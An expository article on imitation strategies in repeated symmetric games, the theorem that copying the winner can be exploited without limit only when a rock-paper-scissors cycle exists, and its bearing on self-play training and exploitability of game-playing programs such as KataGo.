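# Can Copying the Strongest Strategy Be Exploited? Imitation, Self-Play and Rock-Paper-Scissors Cycles

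## Copying the winner, and what it means to exploit a copier

In game theory, imitation means copying the action of whoever has just done better. A copier only has to see which action earned more in the last round. It does not need to know the payoffs in advance, predict anyone's behaviour or plan ahead. Economists have used imitation to model how firms decide how much to produce. Machine-learning researchers use a related method when they train many game-playing programs at once and replace the weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones.

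Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) proved in *Unbeatable Imitation* that in a two-player symmetric game with finitely many actions, an opponent's total lead over the copier stays below a fixed limit unless the game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. The limit holds even if the opponent knows the copier's rule and can predict its next move. Cycles of the same kind can also spoil AI training in which programs improve by playing one another.

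### Games, mixtures and best responses

A game consists of players, the actions available to them, and payoffs. Each player picks an action, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff, a number that the player wants to maximize. In a symmetric two-player game, both players choose from the same set of actions and have the same payoff function π, so a player who chooses x against y earns π(x, y) and the opponent earns π(y, x). Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, but matching pennies is not, because one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ.

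A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess or rock-paper-scissors. Many games are not zero-sum, such as a price war in which both firms can lose money.

A player may also choose at random with fixed probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. A best response is the strategy that earns most against a given opponent or mixture. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper wins half the rounds against this player and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4. Rock averages 0 and scissors −1/4, so paper is the best response. Against a player who picks each action a third of the time, every strategy averages 0. This even split is a Nash mixture, meaning a random mixture of strategies that no strategy beats on average in a symmetric zero-sum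 game. If both players use a Nash mixture, neither can gain by switching alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) treats the Nash mixture as a loose substitute for the best strategy in games that don't have a single best one.

Imitation only makes sense when the players meet more than once. In a repeated game, they play the same game in rounds t = 0, 1, 2, ..., and each can base the next choice on earlier rounds. Below, x_t is the opponent's action in round t and y_t is the imitator's.

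### Relative payoff

What a copier responds to is the gap between two payoffs. Duersch and his co-authors therefore work with the relative payoff, the opponent's payoff minus the imitator's when the opponent plays x and the imitator plays y:

Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x)

If Δ(x, y) is above zero, x beats y. Swapping the actions gives Δ(y, x) = π(y, x) − π(x, y) = −Δ(x, y), and the gap is zero when both players choose the same action. Relative payoffs therefore form a symmetric zero-sum game, whatever the original game. Even when two firms both make a profit, one firm's lead is the other's deficit.

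The game of chicken shows the difference. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is not zero-sum, because the payoffs add up to 6 if both drivers swerve and to 0 if both go straight. In relative payoffs, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 4 − 1 = 3, the one who swerves gets −3, and both get 0 if they make the same choice.

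### Three copying rules

The oldest of the rules, tit-for-tat, repeats whatever the opponent did last:

y_t = x_{t−1}

Tit-for-tat became famous through Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, published in 1980, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tit-for-tat copies its opponent's moves regardless of their payoffs, so it copies bad moves as well as good ones.

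Imitate-if-better copies only a winner:

y_t = x_{t−1} if Δ(x_{t−1}, y_{t−1}) > 0, and y_t = y_{t−1} otherwise

So an imitator changes action only after being beaten. Imitate-the-best, which the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo studied in 1997 in markets with a few competing firms, is the same rule except after a tie, when the player may keep the old action or copy the opponent's. The names can confuse readers of the original papers, because in *Unbeatable Imitation* Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper use "imitate-the-best" for the rule that keeps its action after a tie. They later adopted the separate name "imitate-if-better" for that rule, and their 2013 paper *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* sets out all three rules side by side. Under each rule the first action y_0 is arbitrary, so a copier may start badly.

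In the prisoner's dilemma, an imitate-if-better player who starts by cooperating behaves like Grim Trigger, as Ueda (2025) points out in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*. The imitator cooperates until the opponent defects. The defector earns more in that round, so the imitator copies the defection. After that, the opponent can't earn more than the imitator in any round, so the imitator never returns to cooperating.

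### Chicken against an imitator

Suppose an imitator who follows imitate-if-better starts a game of chicken with "swerve", and the opponent knows this and wants the largest possible total lead.

| Round | Opponent | Imitator | Payoffs (opponent, imitator) | Lead in this round | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight | swerve | 4, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | straight | straight | 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
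| 2 | straight | straight | 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |

In round 0 the opponent goes straight while the imitator swerves, which gives the opponent a lead of 3. Having lost, the imitator copies "straight". If the opponent goes straight again, they crash and neither scores. If the opponent swerves, it gets 1 and the imitator gets 4, which cuts the lead by 3, and the imitator stays with "straight" because it did better. No sequence of moves brings the imitator back to "swerve", so the opponent can gain 3 on it only once. Swerving for some rounds first would only delay this gain, since both players would earn 3 in each of those rounds. Against an imitator that starts with "straight", the opponent can't gain a lead at all.

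Imitate-the-best behaves the same way here, since chicken has ties only when both players have chosen the same action. Tit-for-tat also limits the opponent's total lead to 3, but for a different reason. The opponent can win 3 repeatedly, but has to lose 3 in between by swerving while the copier goes straight, which brings the copier back to "swerve". If the opponent alternates, the total lead runs 3, 0, 3, 0. The 2013 paper calls such a strategy essentially unbeatable, meaning that the opponent's total lead never exceeds the largest relative payoff possible in a single round.

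An opponent also has little reason to take the 3 early on. Over ten rounds, an opponent who always swerves earns 30, and so does the imitator. One who always goes straight earns 4 and leaves the imitator with 1. One who goes straight once and then swerves nine times earns 13, while the imitator earns 37. If the game goes on forever, an opponent who cares about its own total does best to swerve throughout, which means never beating this copier. That changes only if the last round is known. Swerving nine times and going straight in the tenth then earns 31, because the copier has no round left to respond.

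### Self-play and populations

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models. One model plays both sides of two-player text games, and the game's code determines the winner, so the reward needs no human judge. Other training schemes draw opponents from a population of agents that play differently. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes plain self-play as the special case in which the population contains only the current agent. In all these schemes, a strategy is a whole trained program, and a round is an entire match between two programs.

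### What "exploited" can mean

The literature on copying and the literature on self-play both talk about exploitation, and they are often not talking about the same thing.

An opponent exploits a copier by building up a lead over repeated rounds, with the copier reacting after each one. The total lead is the sum of the relative payoffs Δ(x_t, y_t), and if it can grow without limit, the copier is a money pump. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, where an imitator who starts with rock loses to paper, copies paper, loses to scissors, copies scissors, loses to rock, and keeps losing every round. Duersch and colleagues assume an opponent who has unlimited patience, makes no mistakes, and knows the imitator's rule and starting action, so any limit on this opponent's lead also holds for every other opponent. They add up the lead instead of averaging it because a single gain of 3 averaged over infinitely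 many rounds would be zero. The money-pump theorem covers only exploitation in this sense.

Self-play researchers more often have in mind a finished agent that no longer learns. Its exploitability is how much a best response would win against it. The rock-favouring agent in the earlier example has an exploitability of 1/4 per round, and the even mixture has an exploitability of zero. Nobody can compute the exact figure for large games, because that requires going through the whole game, and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, get round this by freezing the agent and training a second one to beat it. Because the first agent no longer changes, this is an ordinary single-player learning problem.

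Their results show why match scores are a poor guide to exploitability. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, they trained an agent by a standard method, and it lost an average of 0.72 per game to a program close to a Nash equilibrium. A best response would have won about 2.4 per game against the agent, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than a best response could win against a player who acts at random. They admit that exploitability can also mislead. In chess, a strong player with one fatal weakness and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, since both can lose every game, so it helps to know how hard the weakness was to find.

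Go supplied the best-known case. *KataGo* is a program that learned by self-play and plays far above human level. The researchers behind *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of it, and the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo was allowed 4,096 steps of search per move. The adversary was not a strong player in general: human amateurs could beat it. KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly tuned adversary still won 56% of its games against an updated KataGo with 65,536 steps of search. (Both papers call the attack "cyclic" after a ring-shaped group of stones on the board, which has nothing to do with cycles among strategies.)

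A low score on this kind of test is weaker evidence than a high one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), for example, describes best-response agents trained against Solly, a self-play program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The agents' winnings fell to about 0.25 units against the more advanced versions of Solly. That is encouraging, but it gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

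Training can also waste computation and fail to improve a learner even when no opponent exploits it. Suppose a learner that always plays rock trains against itself. It switches to paper to beat rock, then to scissors to beat paper, then back to rock to beat scissors. Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent which beats its latest predecessor also beats the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues stress that this can fail in games with cycles, so that training produces one agent after another with no gain in overall strength. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same problem as forgetting, in which the agent may lose its ability to play well against its own earlier versions.

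A simple game shows the difference between a frozen agent, a copier and self-play. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10, and the higher number wins. An agent frozen at 3 loses every round to a best response. A copier that starts at 3 loses seven rounds in a row if the opponent climbs one number at a time, but then it stays at 10 and never loses again. Self-play that starts at 3 also climbs, and each step makes it stronger. So an agent can be fully exploitable even in a game with no cycles, because it stopped learning too early.

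Balduzzi and his co-authors score a pair of agents by the chance that the first beats the second, minus one half. Swapping the agents reverses the sign of that score, just as it does for Δ, so "beats" has the same structure in training as in copying. In both settings, a cycle is a closed chain of strategies in which each one beats the one before it.

Self-play can succeed even in games where strategies can form cycles. Straka and colleagues trained an agent for Generals.io, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map, by having it play only against its current self. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results are good evidence that the agent kept improving during training. We can infer less from them about how it would fare against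 a program trained specifically to beat it, since KataGo was also stronger than any human when it lost to such a program.

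## When a copier can be beaten without limit

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper got the idea for their theorem from an experiment. People played against computer programs in a market game in which two firms choose how much to produce, and each program followed a different learning rule. On average, the people easily beat every program except the one that copied whoever had earned more in the last round. The researchers then asked in which games even a perfect opponent could not beat that program by much. They released their answer as a preprint in 2010 and published it in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2012.

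### The opponent

The perfect opponent knows the imitator's rule and starting action, as before, and cares only about its lead. After rounds 0 to T, that lead is

D(T) = Δ(x_0, y_0) + Δ(x_1, y_1) + ... + Δ(x_T, y_T)

A game has a money pump if, for at least one starting action, some sequence of opponent moves eventually takes D(T) above any given number. It has no money pump if a single limit M on D(T) holds for every starting action and every sequence of moves. Tsakas (2014) defines the term this way in *Beatable Imitation in Symmetric Games with Perturbed Payoffs*, without mentioning a perfect opponent.

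A limit M on the perfect opponent's lead also applies to every other opponent. The imitator never chooses at random, so its starting action and the opponent's moves determine everything it does. An opponent who chooses at random still ends up playing some sequence of moves, and the limit holds for all sequences.

If a game has a money pump, an opponent can build an unlimited lead over an imitator, but may not want to. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors earn 10 if they choose the same action, and otherwise the winner earns 1 and the loser nothing. An opponent who wants the largest lead can win every round and earn 1 each time, but one who wants the largest income will match the imitator's action instead, and both will earn 10 each round.

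Infinite totals are hard to compare, so Duersch and colleagues assume that the opponent prefers one plan to another if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some positive amount. They considered discounting, the more common method, which gives later rounds less weight, but an opponent who discounts may pass up a money pump. If each round counts half as much as the one before, a lead of 1 in every round is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2, so the opponent would prefer a single lead of 3 in the first round.

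### The theorem

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an imitator who starts with rock loses every round to an opponent who repeats the sequence paper, scissors, rock. If the winner of each round earns 1 and the loser nothing, the opponent leads by 300 after 300 rounds. Choosing among the three actions at random with equal probability avoids this, and *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2022) lists that strategy as unbeatable.

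The relative payoffs of this game fit in a small table. The opponent chooses a row, the imitator chooses a column, and each cell shows the opponent's lead.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Every column contains a positive number, so the opponent has a winning reply to anything the imitator does. Duersch and colleagues call any symmetric zero-sum table with this property a generalized rock-paper-scissors matrix. A larger game that lacks this property can still contain such a matrix. It does if deleting the rows and columns of some actions leaves a table in which every column has a positive number.

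In a symmetric two-player game with finitely many actions, an opponent can run a money pump against imitate-if-better if and only if the table of relative payoffs contains a generalized rock-paper-scissors matrix.

Such a matrix needs at least three actions. With two, if x beats y then y can't beat x, so the column for x has no positive number. This is why chicken and the prisoner's dilemma are safe for an imitator. With exactly three actions, each must lose to another, and each of the three pairs has at most one loser, so no pair can tie and each action loses to exactly one other. The game is therefore always rock-paper-scissors, although the wins may differ in size. If they are worth 5, 1 and 0.1, the opponent gains 6.1 per cycle.

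### The proof

Suppose first that the table contains a generalized rock-paper-scissors matrix, and that the imitator starts on one of its actions. The opponent picks a winning reply from the same matrix. The imitator copies that reply, so its next action is also in the matrix, and the opponent again has a winning reply. The opponent can repeat this forever. If the smallest positive number in the matrix is m, the opponent's lead after T rounds is at least m × T, which grows without limit.

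Now suppose that the opponent can run a money pump. We need to find the matrix.

1. The opponent's lead grows only in rounds that it wins, and no single win is worth more than the largest number in the table. An unlimited lead therefore takes infinitely many wins.
2. After each win, the imitator switches to the action that has just beaten it. Write down the imitator's actions in order, adding a new entry only when it switches: z_0, z_1, z_2 and so on. Each entry beats the one before it.
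3. The game has finitely many actions, so this endless list must at some point repeat an action. Say that z_5 is the same action as z_2.
4. Then z_3 beats z_2, z_4 beats z_3, and z_2 beats z_4. Among these three actions, each loses to one of the others, so their columns all contain a positive number. They form a generalized rock-paper-scissors matrix. The same reasoning works wherever the repeat occurs.

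The argument also limits how far ahead the opponent can get in a game without such a matrix. The imitator can never return to an action it has left, so with n actions it loses at most n − 1 rounds. If no single round is worth more than Δ_max, the opponent's total lead is at most (n − 1) × Δ_max. In the earlier number game, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a win worth 1, this limit is 9. An imitator who starts at 1 falls 9 behind if the opponent goes up one number at a time.

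Duersch and colleagues use a slightly different argument, based on the opponent's best play. Against this imitator, the opponent never needs to lose a round. When the opponent loses, the imitator keeps its action, but the same would have happened if the opponent had matched that action and tied. The opponent also never needs to tie before a win, since it could have made the winning move straight away. Its best plan is therefore an unbroken run of wins, which either goes on forever or stops when the opponent has no winning reply left.

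The proof needs a finite number of actions. If players in the number game may name any whole number, there is still no rock-paper-scissors pattern, because the higher number always wins, but the opponent can beat the imitator in every round by naming the next number up. Ueda also assumes a finite set of actions, and leaves open whether the results for games with more players hold when there are infinitely many actions.

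### Searching for a cycle

A game with 100 actions has more than 10^30 possible selections of actions, far too many to check one by one. Duersch and colleagues acknowledge that the check can be cumbersome and offer shortcuts for some classes of games, such as many of the market games that economists study. There is also a much faster general method, because the theorem comes down to a question about cycles.

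We can draw a game with a dot for each action and an arrow from each action to every action that beats it. An opponent can lead the imitator along these arrows. In rock-paper-scissors, they run from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors back to rock. A game contains a generalized rock-paper-scissors matrix exactly when its arrows form a closed loop somewhere. Every action on a loop loses to the next one, so the actions on the loop form such a matrix. Conversely, every action in such a matrix has an arrow to another action in it. Since the number of actions is finite, a path that follows these arrows must eventually revisit an action, which closes a loop.

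Finding a cycle in a set of arrows is a standard problem in computer science. A program can start at any dot and follow arrows while keeping track of its current path. If an arrow leads back to a dot on that path, there is a cycle. If a dot has no unexplored arrows left, the program backs up and never explores that dot again. It follows each arrow at most once, and a game with 100 actions has at most 4,950 arrows, one for each pair of actions.

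Ueda instead gives the condition for a game to be safe, which is that every selection of actions includes at least one that no other action in the selection beats. The actions can then be ranked by putting one that nothing beats at the top, removing it, putting one that no remaining action beats second, and so on. In a game without cycles, every action gets a place, and none loses to an action ranked below it. Each time the imitator loses, it moves up the ranking, so it can lose only a limited number of times.

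If a coin toss decided which action wins in each pair, games with many actions would rarely be free of cycles. With three actions, 6 of the 8 possible outcomes have no cycle. With five, the chance of having no cycle is about 12%, and with ten it is about one in ten million. So an imitator is safe in a game with many actions only if something about the game puts the actions in order, as size does in the number game.

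### A tie that breaks transitivity but not safety

In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Transitive games have no cycles, because in a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, transitivity would require rock to beat itself. An imitator can also be safe in a game that isn't transitive, and *Unbeatable Imitation* gives an example with three actions.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
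| **a** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **c** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here b beats c and c beats a, but a and b tie. The game isn't transitive, because transitivity would require b to beat a. The arrows run from a to c to b and stop there, since nothing beats b.

Suppose the imitator starts on a. The opponent plays c and wins 1, the imitator copies c, the opponent plays b and wins another 1, and the imitator copies b. From then on the opponent can only tie or lose. The opponent's lead of 2 is more than it can win in one round, so imitation isn't essentially unbeatable in this game, but the lead never grows.

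The two conditions can differ only if two different actions tie. Suppose no two different actions tie and the game has no cycle. If A beats B and B beats C, then C can't beat A, because that would complete a cycle, and C can't tie with A either. So A beats C, and the game is transitive.

Duersch and colleagues use the same example to distinguish two kinds of cycle. Two players take turns, each switching to an action that improves its relative payoff. They start in a tie, with the row player on b and the column player on a.

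1. The row player switches to c and wins.
2. The column player switches to c and gets back to a tie.
3. The row player switches to b and wins.
4. The column player switches to a and gets back to a tie, which is where they started.

These players can cycle forever. An imitator can't, because at step 4 it would copy b, the action that had just beaten it, instead of switching to a.

The money-pump theorem depends on exact payoffs wherever only a tie prevents a cycle. Suppose that when one player chooses a and the other b, small random bonuses put each player slightly ahead half the time. If the imitator is on b, the opponent can play a until it wins by a tiny margin, which takes two rounds on average. The imitator then copies a, and the opponent wins 1 with c and 1 with b. This returns the imitator to b after an average of four rounds, with a gain of about 2 for the opponent, and the opponent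 can repeat this forever however small the bonuses are. Tsakas proved that an opponent can run a money pump in a game with random payoffs if and only if there is a loop in which it has some chance of winning at every step and comes out ahead on average over the long run. In one example from the same paper, the opponent could gain at most 2 in total without noise, but gained an average of 4/11 per round with it, even when the noise was arbitrarily small.

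### An action that nothing beats

A game with an action that nothing beats might look safe, since an imitator who reaches that action will never leave it. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) showed in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* that such an action exists exactly when the table for the whole game is not a generalized rock-paper-scissors matrix. A matrix is of this kind if every column has a winning row, which means that every action loses to something. So a game in which every action can be beaten always has a money pump.

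The converse fails because the money-pump theorem applies to every selection of actions, not only to the whole table. One example in the companion paper adds a fourth action, B, to rock-paper-scissors, and nothing beats B. Suppose B beats each of the other three by 1.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
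| **B** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The column for B has no positive number, so the whole table is not a generalized rock-paper-scissors matrix. An imitator who starts on rock still loses every round, since the opponent can play paper, scissors and rock in turn as before. The imitator would stop losing once it played B, but it can only copy what the opponent plays, and the opponent has good reason to avoid B. Playing B would win the opponent one more round, but the imitator would then copy it and the opponent could never win again.

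An imitator who starts on B, by contrast, never loses a round, so whether copying is safe can depend on the starting action. Under the theorem, a game is exploitable if at least one starting action allows a money pump, so this game falls in the same class as ordinary rock-paper-scissors even though one of its four starting actions is safe.

### Which starting actions are safe

A starting action is unsafe exactly when a chain of winning replies leads from it into a cycle. Given such a chain, the opponent plays its replies in order, the imitator follows, and once the imitator reaches the cycle the opponent can win forever. Conversely, if the opponent can run a money pump from some starting action, the list of the imitator's actions in the proof above begins with that action and eventually repeats itself, so it is a chain of winning replies that leads into a cycle.

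An action can be unsafe without being on a cycle. Suppose we add two actions, W and V, to the last game. W loses to rock and B, V loses only to B, and all other pairs that involve W or V tie.

| Starting action | Loses to | Where the opponent can lead the imitator | Largest total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | paper, B | round the cycle | unlimited |
| Paper | scissors, B | round the cycle | unlimited |
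| Scissors | rock, B | round the cycle | unlimited |
| W | rock, B | to rock, then round the cycle | unlimited |
| V | B | to B | 1 |
| B | nothing | nowhere | 0 |

W doesn't beat anything, so no cycle passes through it, but an imitator who starts on W is no better off than one who starts on rock. V doesn't beat anything either, but only B beats it, so an imitator who starts on V loses once and is then safe.

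Ueda's ranking procedure sorts the starting actions in any finite game into safe and unsafe ones for an imitator. It first removes every action that nothing beats, then every action that no remaining action beats, and repeats until it can remove no more. Here it removes B first and V second, then stops because rock, paper, scissors and W each lose to another remaining action. These remaining actions are unsafe because the opponent always has a winning reply among them. A removed action is safe because it loses only to actions removed in earlier passes, so an imitator who starts on one from the third pass, for example, can lose at most two rounds.

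## Games in which copying loses only a bounded amount

In a finite game without a cycle, the opponent's total lead has a limit, but the limit may be large. Duersch and colleagues therefore use two grades of safety: "no money pump", which requires only that the lead have some limit, and "essentially unbeatable", which requires that the lead never exceed Δ_max, the most anyone can win in a single round.

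The two grades differ only if the size of a lead matters. Ueda calls a strategy unbeatable if its average payoff over infinitely many rounds is at least as high as the opponent's. Under that definition, a total lead of 3 or 3,000 makes no difference, because either one averages out to zero.

### A ladder of four strategies

Suppose a game has four strategies, numbered 0 to 3, and the higher number always wins. The imitator starts on 0. In one version, the relative payoff is the difference between the numbers, so 3 beats 0 by 3 and 2 beats 1 by 1. In the other, every win is worth 1. The opponent can lead the imitator from 0 to 3 in one jump or in several steps.

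| Opponent's route | Total lead if the gap counts | Total lead if every win is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, then 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 |
| 1, then 2, then 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 |

When the size of the gap counts, the opponent gains 3 in total by any route to the top. This equals the largest gap in a single round, so imitation is essentially unbeatable. When every win is worth 1, the opponent does best to win as narrowly as possible, and the imitator loses three times the largest single-round gap on the way up. On a ladder of n strategies the imitator loses n − 1, as in the earlier number game, and there is still no money pump.

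### Why ratings limit the loss

The first version of the ladder is an additive game, meaning that every strategy has a rating f and the relative payoff is the difference of the ratings:

Δ(x, y) = f(x) − f(y)

Duersch and colleagues use a definition that looks looser but is equivalent, Δ(x, y) = f(x) + g(y). Two players who choose the same action have a relative payoff of zero, so f(x) + g(x) = 0 for every x, which means g = −f.

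Their proof that imitation is essentially unbeatable in additive games has three steps.

1. After each round, the imitator's next action has a rating at least as high as the action the opponent has just played, so f(y_{t+1}) ≥ f(x_t). If the opponent won, the imitator copies x_t and the ratings are equal. If the opponent didn't win, the imitator keeps y_t, and f(y_t) must be at least f(x_t), since otherwise x_t would have won.
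2. The opponent's total lead is D(T) = f(x_0) − f(y_0) + f(x_1) − f(y_1) + ... + f(x_T) − f(y_T).
3. Group f(x_0) with −f(y_1), f(x_1) with −f(y_2), and so on. By step 1, no group is above zero. Only −f(y_0) at the start and f(x_T) at the end are left over.

The intermediate terms cancel (a telescoping sum), so D(T) ≤ f(x_T) − f(y_0) = Δ(x_T, y_0) ≤ Δ_max. However long the game, D(T) is at most the gap between the opponent's latest action and the imitator's first one.

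The argument works for any rule that copies the opponent after a loss and, after a tie or a win, either keeps its action or copies the opponent's. Imitate-the-best and tit-for-tat are both such rules. Unlike the money-pump theorem, the argument doesn't need a finite number of actions. It only needs Δ to have a largest value, which it does if, for example, the players choose any number between 0 and 12 and the payoffs have no sudden jumps.

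### Duopoly and other additive games

Additive games are more common than the definition suggests. The standard example is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce. If the price is a constant b minus the total quantity, and producing x costs c(x), a firm's profit is

π(x, y) = x(b − x − y) − c(x)

The only term that mixes the two quantities is −xy. It appears in both firms' profits, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

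Δ(x, y) = [bx − x² − c(x)] − [by − y² − c(y)]

The rating of a quantity x is therefore f(x) = bx − x² − c(x). With b = 12 and no costs, f(x) = 12x − x², which is highest at x = 6.

Suppose the imitator starts by producing 4, the Nash equilibrium quantity. If the opponent also produces 4, the price is 4 and both earn 16. If the opponent produces 6, the price falls to 2, the opponent earns 12 and the imitator 8, for a lead of 4. The imitator then copies 6, and the lead can never grow again. If the opponent produces 5 before 6, it gains a lead of 3 and then another 1, for the same total. The worst start for the imitator is to produce nothing, because it can then fall 36 behind, the largest single-round gap if quantities run from 0 to 12.

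The opponent gives up profit to gain the lead of 4. Once the imitator produces 6, the opponent can earn at most 9 per round, by producing 3, while the imitator earns 18. If both firms produce 6, the price is zero, which is also the cost of producing one more unit, as under perfect competition. Vega-Redondo found in 1997 that a market of only imitators ends up at the competitive quantity if the firms occasionally make small mistakes.

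The same cancellation works whenever the payoff has the form f(x) + g(y) + a(x, y), where a(x, y) = a(y, x). Any such shared term drops out. Duersch and colleagues list several games of this type, including these:

- In a public goods game, both players enjoy the same benefit and each pays for its own contribution. The relative payoff is the difference in costs, so whoever contributes less is ahead.
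- In a common-pool resource game, such as two boats fishing the same lake, each player divides its effort between the shared resource and other work. The shared resource pays less per unit of effort as total effort rises, and the mixed term cancels as it does in the duopoly.
- In a minimum-effort game, both players receive the lower of the two efforts and each pays for its own, so whoever makes less effort is ahead.

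Duersch and colleagues originally planned to study two conditions that economists often use. Under increasing differences, a player gains more from raising its own action when the other player's action is higher, and under decreasing differences it gains less. They showed in their companion paper that for relative payoffs, both conditions are equivalent to additivity.

### Games with two actions

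Every symmetric game with two actions is additive, and a short direct proof shows that imitation is essentially unbeatable in such games. If the two actions tie, neither player ever gets ahead. Otherwise one action beats the other by d, and the opponent can gain d only while the imitator is on the worse action. As in chicken, an opponent can gain d only once against imitate-if-better, and has to lose d before gaining it again against tit-for-tat. The ratings are d for the better action and 0 for the other, so in chicken they are 3 for "straight" and 0 for "swerve".

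This limits the opponent's lead over the imitator, but not how much income the imitator may lose. In an example from Duersch and colleagues, the action that nothing beats is bad for both players.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player earns more with A than with B whatever the other player does, but when one plays A and the other plays B, the one playing B earns 1 more. If the imitator starts with A and the opponent plays B once, the opponent gets ahead by 1 and the imitator plays B from then on. The imitator could earn 4 per round before the switch but at most 2 after it. The opponent is also worse off, earning at most 1 per round from then on.

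### Weaker conditions that rule out a money pump

Imitation can be essentially unbeatable even in a game that isn't additive. *Once Beaten, Never Again* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) shows this with a coordination game that either player can decline to join. Action B beats action A by 3, and staying out ties with both. Ratings can't reproduce these results, because the two ties would require A and B to have the same rating. But the imitator can lose only once, by 3, when it starts on A.

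Other conditions only rule out a money pump. One uses a potential, an idea that game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996. A generalized ordinal potential assigns every pair of actions a number that rises whenever one player alone switches actions and improves its payoff. In a finite game, players who take turns improving must eventually stop, because the number can't rise forever.

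If the relative payoffs have such a potential, there is no money pump. Each round of a money pump contains two improving switches, one by the opponent from a tie to a win and one by the imitator from a loss to a tie, so a cycle of wins would make the potential rise forever. On the ladder where every win is worth 1, the sum of the two players' positions is a potential, because a player can improve only by moving up. The slow climb shows that such a potential doesn't make imitation essentially unbeatable.

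An imitator's losses are also bounded if relative payoffs are single-peaked, meaning that the actions can be ordered so that, against any given opposing action, the relative payoff never falls before some point and never rises after it. The Nash demand game is an example. Two players each demand a share of a pot of 10. Both get what they demanded if the shares add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Against a demand of 3, a player's lead grows as its own demand rises to 7, and drops to zero beyond that. An imitator that starts at 3 can lose 4 to an opponent that demands 7. The imitator then demands 7 too, and the opponent can't extend its lead.

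A finite game with single-peaked relative payoffs cannot contain a cycle. Duersch and colleagues showed in the companion paper that every such game has an action that no other action beats. Deleting some of the actions leaves the payoffs single-peaked, so every subset of actions also contains one that no other action in the subset beats, whereas in a cycle every action is beaten by another.

*Unbeatable Imitation* introduces the single-peaked result by stating that imitation is essentially unbeatable in such games, but Duersch and colleagues prove only that there is no money pump. The stronger claim is false. In the earlier game where c beats a, b beats c, and a and b tie, the relative payoffs are single-peaked in the order a, b, c, yet the opponent can gain 2, twice the largest single-round gap.

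A third condition concerns games in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on a total, such as the total quantity in a market. Duersch and colleagues proved that a finite game of this type has no money pump if

- some action is never beaten,
- the payoff is single-peaked in a player's own action when the total is fixed, and
- whenever a larger action does at least as well as a smaller one at some total, it also does at least as well at any lower total.

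This covers Cournot duopolies with any falling price curve and any rising cost function, as long as profit is single-peaked. It also covers a contest in which two players bid for a prize, pay their bids whatever happens, and win with a probability proportional to the bid. If the prize is worth 10, the relative payoff is

Δ(x, y) = (x − y) × (10/(x + y) − 1)

The bid closer to 5 always earns more, so there is no cycle and the contest has no money pump. Suppose the bids are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the imitator starts at 0. An opponent who bids 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn gains 9, 2.33, 1, 0.43 and 0.11 on the imitator, about 12.9 in total. This total exceeds 9, the largest single-round gap, so imitation isn't essentially unbeatable.

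### When tit-for-tat is safe

Tit-for-tat needs a stricter condition than imitate-if-better. Duersch and colleagues proved that it is essentially unbeatable in exact potential games and in no others. An exact potential game has a function P(x, y) such that whenever either player switches strategy alone, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as P does. In chicken, P is 1 if exactly one driver goes straight and 0 otherwise.

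A symmetric two-player game has an exact potential exactly when its relative payoffs are additive. If P is an exact potential, then P(x, y) = P(y, x) by symmetry. The difference π(x, y) − P(x, y) doesn't depend on x, so it is some function h(y) of the other player's action. Subtracting the two players' payoffs cancels P and leaves Δ(x, y) = h(y) − h(x), which is additive with f = −h. Conversely, if Δ is additive, then π(x, y) + f(y) is an exact potential.

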